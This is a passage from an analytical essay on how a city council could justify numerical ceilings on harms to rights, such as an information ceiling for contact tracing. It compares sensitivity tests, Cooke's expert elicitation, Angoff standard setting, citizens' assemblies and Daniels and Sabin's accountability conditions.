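Testing every possible cut-off isn't a solution either. When Alkire and Nogales Carvajal counted anyone with at least one deprivation as poor, everybody was poor in 11 percent of the regions they studied. When they counted only people deprived in everything, 75 percent of regions had no poverty. The order of countries will change at such extremes, but nobody proposes to use them, so the change is not an argument against a cut-off of a third.

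The city's ranges need a defence as well. The next table shows how the shares change under other assumptions that look just as reasonable.

| Assumption | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original ranges, independent ceilings | 42% | 44% | 12% | 2% |
| Life range starts at 0.04 instead of 0.05 | 45% | 42% | 12% | 2% |
| Liberty from 0.35 to 0.65, information from 0.30 to 0.50 | 19% | 54% | 24% | 3% |
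| Original ranges, but all three ceilings rise and fall together | 25% | 58% | 4% | 13% |

Extending one range by 0.01 is enough to put A in front. The third row centres the ranges on the city's actual ceilings. The original ranges for liberty and information extend further below those ceilings than above them, which favours A. The last row drops the assumption that the ceilings are independent. A councillor who is strict about liberty may well be strict about life and information too, so low ceilings tend to occur together, as do high ones. The lockdown's share then rises from 2 to 13 percent, because the two high ceilings it needs now usually occur together.

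The figure of 44 percent is B's share of a box whose bounds somebody chose, with every point in the box counted equally, so it is not the probability that B is the right policy. An analyst could get 100 percent for B by testing life from 0.12 to 0.18, liberty from 0.40 to 0.60 and information from 0.30 to 0.44. Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may "massage" their ranges in this way to get a more convenient result, and they want auditors to check whether anyone has inflated or deflated the uncertainty. For a ceiling, auditors would ask what is wrong with the values just outside the range. If the information range stops at 0.44, the council should be able to give a reason for rejecting 0.45 other than that it would let phone tracing pass.

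### What stability is worth

Alkire and Nogales Carvajal argue that a cut-off needs a compelling justification if the results are highly sensitive to it, and that the demand for justification may be "less exacting" if the results hold across the plausible values. This is sensible advice about where to spend effort, because if every defensible information ceiling leads to B, choosing 0.40 by convention does no harm.

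But a stable decision is not evidence that the ceiling is right. If the other ceilings stay the same, B is the choice under every information ceiling from 0.25 to just under 0.45. Those ceilings permit very different intrusions, and they can't all be the correct limit on what a city may do to its residents. The test supports choosing B to the extent that the range is defensible, but it doesn't support a ceiling of 0.40 over one of 0.30.

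The decision's stability also depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose someone proposes a fifth policy with a benefit of 60 and the same scores as B, except for 0.41 on information. The switch point drops from 0.45 to 0.41, which leaves the ceiling only 0.01 away from a different decision. Someone could propose such a policy in the next epidemic, so the council would have to repeat the test each time. An official who wanted the ceiling to look uncontroversial could leave the fifth policy off the list.

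An unstable result is often more useful, because it replaces a hard question about a number with easier questions about outcomes. The council only needs to decide whether the life ceiling is at least 0.10, which means deciding whether the city may adopt a policy that causes as many deaths as manual tracing does. For liberty, it has to decide whether the policy may make contacts isolate as manual tracing does, and for information, whether it may involve the records that tracing staff collect.

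The council should base its answers to the three questions on what B does to residents, not on B's benefit. If it answers yes to all three, B is admissible, and its share of the remaining combinations rises from 44 to 81 percent. Phone tracing accounts for most of the other 19 percent. To choose between B and phone tracing, the council has to decide whether the city may keep a central record of everyone's contacts.

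## Asking experts and the public where to put the cut-off

If the council asks a panel whether the city may keep a central record of everyone's contacts, it should make clear whether it is asking how badly the record would harm residents' control over their information or how much harm of that kind is acceptable. Later events can show that an expert misjudged the size of the harm, but they won't settle how much a city may do.

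An answer about size alone can change the decision. Phone tracing's expected information score was 0.45, assuming a 10 percent chance that hackers would publish the records. With a 1 percent chance, the score would be 0.396, and the city would adopt phone tracing without changing the ceiling of 0.40.

### Cooke's method

Expert elicitation is a structured way to obtain and combine numerical judgments from experts. In the version that the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft in the Netherlands, the analyst tests the experts before relying on them, usually with about ten questions from their own field. The analyst already knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them. For example, a city worried about data leaks might ask how many public bodies reported a theft of health records last year.

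For each question, an expert gives three figures. The true answer should have a 5 percent chance of being below the lowest figure, a 50 percent chance of being below the middle one and a 95 percent chance of being below the highest. The expert then answers the city's own questions in the same way.

The calibration score measures whether the true answers fall where the expert expected. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the calculation. The three figures divide the possible answers into four ranges, with probabilities p of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. If s is the share of the N true answers that fell in each range, the analyst adds up s × ln(s / p) over the four ranges and multiplies by 2N:

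T = 2N × Σ s ln(s / p).

T is 0 when the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they move apart. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. The analyst calculates it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table compares two invented experts on ten test questions.

| | Below the lowest figure | Lowest to middle | Middle to highest | Above the highest | T | Calibration |
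| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Careful expert | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| Overconfident expert | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the analyst also scores informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Even if the overconfident expert is twice as informative, the careful one gets more than 99 percent of the weight. Suppose the careful expert puts the chance of a leak at 1 percent and the overconfident one puts it at 10 percent. The weighted estimate is just over 1 percent, so phone tracing passes. With equal weights, the estimate is 5.5 percent and the expected score is 0.42, so phone tracing fails.

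In Cooke's method, experts whose calibration is below a minimum get no weight. The analyst sets this cut-off at the value that makes the combined forecast score best on the test questions. Because the answers to those questions are known, the analyst has a reason for the cut-off's exact value.

### Performance weights against equal weights

Testing experts makes sense because many are badly calibrated. *Expert Elicitation*, an article on Cooke's method, reports that fewer than a third of individual experts were statistically accurate in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. But this doesn't show whether weighting experts by their answers to test questions works better than taking a simple average.

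Researchers can rarely check forecasts of the quantities a study was about, because those quantities are usually hard to observe. Instead, they calculate the experts' weights from some of the test questions and check the combined forecast on the others. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42. Their combined score, which multiplies calibration by informativeness, was on average 1.63 times the score for equal weights.

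The gain came from narrower ranges. Average calibration was slightly lower with performance weights, at 0.43 against 0.54, where a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. Earlier tests were also less favourable. Clemen found performance weights ahead in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck, and Lin and Cheng found no significant difference across 40. Colson and Cooke reply that those tests were biased against performance weights because they left out one question at a time, which gives more weight to experts who did badly on the omitted question when that question is being forecast.

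Cooke helped write both favourable analyses, and the weights are designed to raise the combined score. The distance between the middle of the combined forecast and the true value is a more neutral measure. Averaging the experts' middle figures gave errors 1.65 times as large as combining their full ranges with performance weights, and 1.46 times as large as combining them with equal weights. So most of the improvement came from using the full ranges, and performance weights reduced the error by only about another 12 percent. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle figures was 533, but both ways of combining the full ranges came close to the correct number, 200. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, warns that single-figure forecasts can contain such extreme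 errors that their average may never stabilise, however many forecasts are included.

Performance weights can also let very few people determine the result. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine surgeons and trainees estimated elderly patients' chances of dying within 30 days. Two trainees received 93 percent of the weight. The combined estimates ranged from 12 to 51 percent, compared with 21 to 63 percent under equal weights. The weighted estimates may well be better, but they depend on how two people performed on 14 questions.

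Experts' test scores also depend on which questions they are asked. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, looked at where the true answers fell within the ranges given by 20 ice-sheet experts. Differences between questions explained 55 percent of the variation, while differences between experts explained less than 2 percent. If several questions have a common cause, such as one unusually warm year, a single surprise can make every expert look bad. Calleo's simulations show that the usual calculation can then reject up to 68 percent of well-calibrated experts when it should reject 5 percent. In three real studies, 18 to 21 related questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. A city that tests its experts with ten questions about the same wave of cyberattacks therefore gets much less evidence than ten independent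 questions would provide.

### The Sheffield method and Delphi rounds

In the Sheffield method, experts reach a single answer through discussion. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes the steps. A facilitator trains the experts in probability, and they declare their interests and share their evidence. Each expert then gives a lowest and highest possible value, a middle value and two quartiles, and the facilitator fits a curve to those figures. The group compares the curves and discusses why they differ. The facilitator asks experts who still disagree what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the whole discussion, which lets them settle on a group answer without giving up their own opinions.

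Williams and colleagues compared the Sheffield method with Cooke's weights and equal weights on questions with known answers, and it did best. But they had only three experts, all involved in developing or studying the medical test under discussion. This is very weak evidence compared with Cooke's 49 studies, though it at least shows that discussion didn't spoil the experts' estimates.

Experts in a Delphi study answer questions without meeting, learn how their answers compare with the group's, and may revise them in the next round. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* that researchers haven't settled how much agreement counts as consensus, and have used thresholds from 51 to 80 percent. A version of Delphi from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) avoids the problem by averaging the experts' ranges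 after a fixed number of rounds.

Anonymity spares junior experts from having to contradict their seniors in public, but seeing the group's average can still influence anyone's answer. Soares and colleagues describe anchoring, in which people fix on the first value they see and adjust too little. If experts' answers converge after they see the average, the experts may have learned from one another or may simply have moved toward the number.

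### How examiners set pass marks

Teachers face something closer to the council's problem of acceptability when they choose a pass mark. In the Angoff method, each judge estimates, for every question, what percentage of students who are only just good enough to pass would get it right. A judge who answers 80, 60 and 40 percent for three questions has set a pass mark of 60 percent, and the panel usually takes the average of its members' marks. In the contrasting-groups method, teachers sort students they know into competent and not competent, and an analyst sets the pass mark at the exam score that best separates the two groups.

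Different panels set different pass marks for the same exam. *Standard setting in Australian medical schools* (Ward, Chiavaroli and colleagues, 2018) compared nine schools that had judged the same 49 questions. Four schools set the pass mark at 50 percent, one at 55 and four at 60, although students at the participating schools performed about equally well. One school gave borderline students a 50 percent chance of answering correctly on 39 of the questions, regardless of difficulty. Judges generally overestimated how well borderline students would do on hard questions and underestimated how well they would do on easy ones.

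Individual judges differ even more. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026), ten teachers judged a 120-question exam, and their pass marks ranged from 59 to 81. The students averaged 74.6, with a standard deviation of 15. If their results were roughly bell-shaped, the most lenient teacher would have failed about 15 percent of them and the strictest about two-thirds.

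Changing the method can also change the mark. *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* reports one study in which the Angoff and contrasting-groups marks differed significantly and another in which they didn't, and concludes that most of the literature finds differences between methods. Some researchers see nothing wrong with this, because the methods set judges different tasks. In *Standard setting anchor statements*, Burr, Martin and colleagues (2021) object to the Angoff task, in which judges guess how many weak students know the answer, and propose that judges rate how important it is for a student to know it. Their objection also applies to rights, where predicting what an average city would do is a poor substitute for judging what a city should be allowed to do.

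Judges agree more closely after they receive feedback. *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests* describes a 1990 experiment in which judges agreed most after hearing about the panel's first ratings. *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams*, about Korean nursing exams, found wide disagreement on 36 questions after the first round on one mock exam. After discussion and practice, the same panel disagreed that widely on only three questions in its first ratings of the next exam. In *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods*, Kim, Kang and Park (2022) report that 14 panelists converged on a mark of 198 points over five rounds and 800 minutes. None of these studies could check whether the panels had moved toward the right mark, and *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* calls setting a cut-off "a complex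 policy-making process" rather than a mathematical technique.

### Five judges and seven cases

The contrasting-groups method is easier to adapt to rights because nobody has to imagine a barely acceptable policy. Suppose the city writes seven short descriptions of ways to handle residents' information and gives them to five judges in random order. The judges sort them into acceptable and unacceptable. They don't see the scores, which might anchor them, or the benefits, because the ceiling is supposed to apply however large the benefits are. The city also leaves out its four actual policies, so that nobody can set the ceiling with one of them in mind.

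| Information score | Case | Judges who accept it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | Clinics report how many people tested positive in each district | 5 |
| 0.20 | Staff ask infected people whom they met and delete the answers after two weeks | 5 |
| 0.30 | Staff also collect guest lists from restaurants and employers | 4 |
| 0.40 | Every phone must record contacts, but the record stays there until the owner releases it | 3 |
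| 0.50 | Phones send every contact to a city server, with the time and place | 1 |
| 0.60 | The server keeps those records for five years | 1 |
| 0.80 | The police may search the server | 0 |

A majority accepts the case at 0.40 and rejects the one at 0.50. Any ceiling from 0.40 to just under 0.50 fits those verdicts, so they don't settle whether phone tracing, at 0.45, is within the limit.

The city could try to combine the individual judges' cut-offs into a single number. Each judge accepts every case up to some point and rejects the rest. If each cut-off is set halfway between the last case the judge accepts and the first one the judge rejects, the five cut-offs are 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.70. Phone tracing passes if the city uses their median, 0.45, but fails if it uses their mean, 0.44. If the city replaced one of the judges at 0.45 with someone who agreed with the judge at 0.35,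 the median would drop to 0.35 and the mean to 0.42, and phone tracing would fail under both.

So the result depends on who is on the panel and on whether the mean or the median is used. A larger panel would help with the first problem. Kassab and colleagues estimate that the reliability of a panel's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, would rise from 0.53 with four judges to 0.85 with twenty. The choice between the mean and the median would remain. There is some reason to prefer the majority's verdicts to either average, because counting verdicts requires only that the cases be in order, not that the steps between them be equal.

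The city could close the gap by describing another case with a score of about 0.45. But that case would be phone tracing or something very similar, so the judges would be voting on the policy itself. The ceiling would be useful only later, for applying the same verdict to policies the judges had never seen.

### What agreement can show

If all five judges divided the cases at the same place, they might share the same values. They might also all be data protection lawyers who learned from the same textbook, or the facilitator might have mentioned 0.40 beforehand. When experts estimate the size of an impact, test questions with known answers help to tell knowledge from a shared mistake. There are no such questions for acceptability, so Cooke's weights, which are based on them, have no counterpart here. Borrowing the weights from the impact estimates would be a mistake, because it would give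 theerson best at predicting leaks the most say over how much privacy everyone else should give up.

Despite this serious limit, experts can still help in two ways. They can check whether a judge's verdicts are consistent. If someone accepts a city server that stores everyone's meetings but rejects a record that never leaves the phone, either they have a reason the scale leaves out or one of the verdicts should change. Experts can also work out the consequences of a proposed ceiling, such as which policies it would have ruled out in the last three epidemics and how many infections those policies would have prevented. A judge may reasonably reconsider after seeing these results. Both kinds of help improve a judge's decision, but they don't determine where the ceiling should be, because a very strict judge and a very lenient one can both be consistent and well informed.

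Lawyers have a stronger claim to be consulted on the cut-off, because they know which intrusions courts have allowed. An analyst could test them by asking them to predict rulings that courts are about to publish, then use Cooke's method to weight their judgments by the results. If a well-calibrated lawyer sees an 80 percent chance that a court will strike down phone tracing, the council badly needs to know. The council would still have to decide what to do about a policy that is lawful but objectionable. Courts also rarely state limits as scores, so somebody has to place their rulings on the scale.

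Language models can rate thousands of cases cheaply, and on exams they agree with each other more than people do. In Kassab and colleagues' study, five models set pass marks from 66 to 72, with almost the same average as the ten teachers. But the models learned from overlapping collections of text, which could explain their agreement. Their ratings have been much less steady on rights. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), Samway, Takagi and colleagues had eleven models respond to scenarios in which a government limits a right, and scored the answers from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 2.8 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. In English, telling the models to champion government authority instead of individual rights moved the average by 3.1 points. Four people rated 20 of the scenarios, and the written answers of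 nine models differed significantly from theirs, mostly by accepting more restrictions. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be steadier, but a steady rating of 0.40 would still need a reason. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weights to panels of models, which again works only for questions with known answers.

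### A citizens' assembly chooses a number of weeks

If expertise doesn't settle what is acceptable, the council could ask residents. A survey would be quick, but answers can change with the wording, as they did in the experiments on killing some people to save others. A citizens' panel gives a small group, usually selected to resemble the population, time to hear evidence and argue before voting.

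Ireland used a citizens' assembly to consider a time limit for abortion, an issue where many people see two rights in conflict. At the time, its constitution gave a pregnant woman and the unborn an equal right to life, which ruled out nearly all abortions. Parliament set up the assembly in 2016, with 99 members of the public and a judge as chair. The members heard from doctors, lawyers, ethicists and campaigners on both sides over several weekends and voted in April 2017. Almost two-thirds of those voting thought abortion should be lawful whatever the woman's reasons. That group disagreed about how late in pregnancy this should apply, with slightly more choosing 12 weeks than 22 and a few wanting no limit.

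A parliamentary committee then recommended a 12-week limit. Its reasons included that a law allowing abortion only after rape would force victims to prove what had happened to them, and that women were already taking pills bought online in early pregnancy. Voters removed the constitutional ban in 2018, and parliament put that limit into law.

The assembly clearly supported a change that politicians had avoided for years, but its support for the number was much weaker. The ballot offered only 12 weeks, 22 weeks or no limit, so nobody could vote for 16, and the members who wanted a limit were almost evenly divided. The committee's reasons favour some early period in which nobody asks for an explanation, but they barely favour 12 weeks over 11 or 13. A panel on the city's information ceiling would likewise probably give a convincing verdict on whether the city may keep a central record, but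 a much less convincing one on whether the ceiling should be 0.40 or 0.45, and whoever wrote the ballot would have a good deal of influence over that number.

### Daniels and Sabin's four conditions

In the 1990s, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin studied how American health insurers decided which treatments to pay for. Reasonable people disagreed about the principles, and Daniels and Sabin expected them to go on disagreeing. No agreed theory was precise enough to settle the cases. They therefore asked what would make a decision legitimate to a patient who was denied coverage, and proposed four conditions, which they called accountability for reasonableness.

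The decision-maker must publish its limits and the reasons for them. Fair-minded people must be able to accept those reasons as relevant to meeting everyone's needs with limited resources. People must be able to challenge a decision, and the decision-maker must be ready to revise it in light of new evidence or arguments. Somebody must enforce the other three conditions.

Publication would require the city to give its reasons for the 0.40 ceiling as well as the number. The relevance condition would exclude reasons such as the mayor having already bought the software. An appeal could bring in facts that the panel never considered. For example, a woman hiding from a violent former partner might show that a contact record would reveal where she sleeps, which would be a reason to raise the policy's score and perhaps to lower the ceiling. Over time, published reasons become something like case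 law, and a later council that treats a similar policy differently has to explain why.

These four conditions are much better at ruling out bad reasons than at selecting a number, since a council could meet all of them with a ceiling of 0.35 or 0.45. They are still demanding by present standards. Russo Botero and Scott (2025), in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, observe that the EU's fundamental rights impact assessments are self-assessments with few procedural requirements. They want organisations to involve the people affected, answer their concerns, explain decisions and keep open the option of not using the system at all. They also want a way to challenge the results. Their example of what happens without such safeguards is RisCanvi, an algorithm that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to help predict who will reoffend. For years prisoners received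 no information about the assessment or its consequences, so they could hardly have appealed against it.

### Limits set by each affected person

People could each set their own limit instead of agreeing on one. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) proposes this for robots and other AI systems in the home. Its model draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that an act is permissible if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person has a limit for each value, such as privacy or autonomy, and a weight for how strongly an action affects that value. A reason counts only if its weight reaches the person's limit, so the limit is a minimum for being considered, not a maximum on the action's effect. The system then follows the strongest individual reason, however many people are on the other side.

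In one example, a home assistant knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette and has to decide whether to tell the person's partner. The smoker gives the loss of privacy a weight of 3, and the partner gives the loss of autonomy from not knowing a weight of 2. All the limits are 2, so both reasons count, and the assistant keeps the secret because privacy has the greater weight. If the smoker's limit for privacy were 4, the privacy reason would not count and the assistant would tell the partner.

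The model accounts for differences between people that a common ceiling ignores, much as the British test for medical warnings depends on what matters to the particular patient. But it puts the smoker's 3 and the partner's 2 on one scale, although the two people may not use the numbers the same way. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that people could manipulate the outcome by changing their preferences, and that in practice designers would typically assign the weights or infer them from context. In a city of a million, one resident who reported a large enough weight could block any policy. Personal limits therefore suit choices that the city can make separately for each resident, such as whether that resident's phone keeps a record, but not a central server that works only if nearly everyone is on it.

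### What to write down

Whichever procedure the council uses, others can check the result only if the council keeps a proper record. Such records are often poor. Soares and colleagues cite a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, the body that advises the English health service on which treatments to fund. Twenty-three used some form of expert elicitation, but only four appraisals gave specific details of the method. EFSA's *Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation in food and feed safety risk assessment* (2014) treats documentation as one of five main challenges, along with framing the question, selecting the experts, eliciting their uncertainty and combining their answers.

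The record for a cut-off on harm to a right needs a few more entries, because it has to separate estimates of how large the harm is from judgments about how much harm is acceptable. The record for the city's information ceiling, with the five judges above, might look like this.

| What to record | Entry for the information ceiling |
| --- | --- |
| Question | The exact wording, and the fact that the judges did not see scores or benefits |
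| Scale | The seven descriptions, their scores and the people who scored them |
| Judges | How the city chose the five, their professions and interests, and which affected groups had nobody on the panel |
| Verdicts | Each judge's verdicts and reasons, before and after discussion |
| Feedback | Everything the facilitator told the judges, including any number |
| Rule for combining | Majority verdict, which allows 0.40 to just under 0.50; the median would give 0.45 and the mean 0.44 |
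| Estimates of size | The chance of a leak, with each expert's range and test results |
| Decision | 0.40, the strictest ceiling that fits the majority's verdicts, with the council's reason for choosing the strict end |
| Challenge | How residents can appeal, who enforces the ceiling and when the council will review it |

The judges' verdicts from before the discussion are worth keeping even if the judges end up unanimous. Without them, nobody can tell whether five judges agreed from the start or four of them deferred to the fifth.
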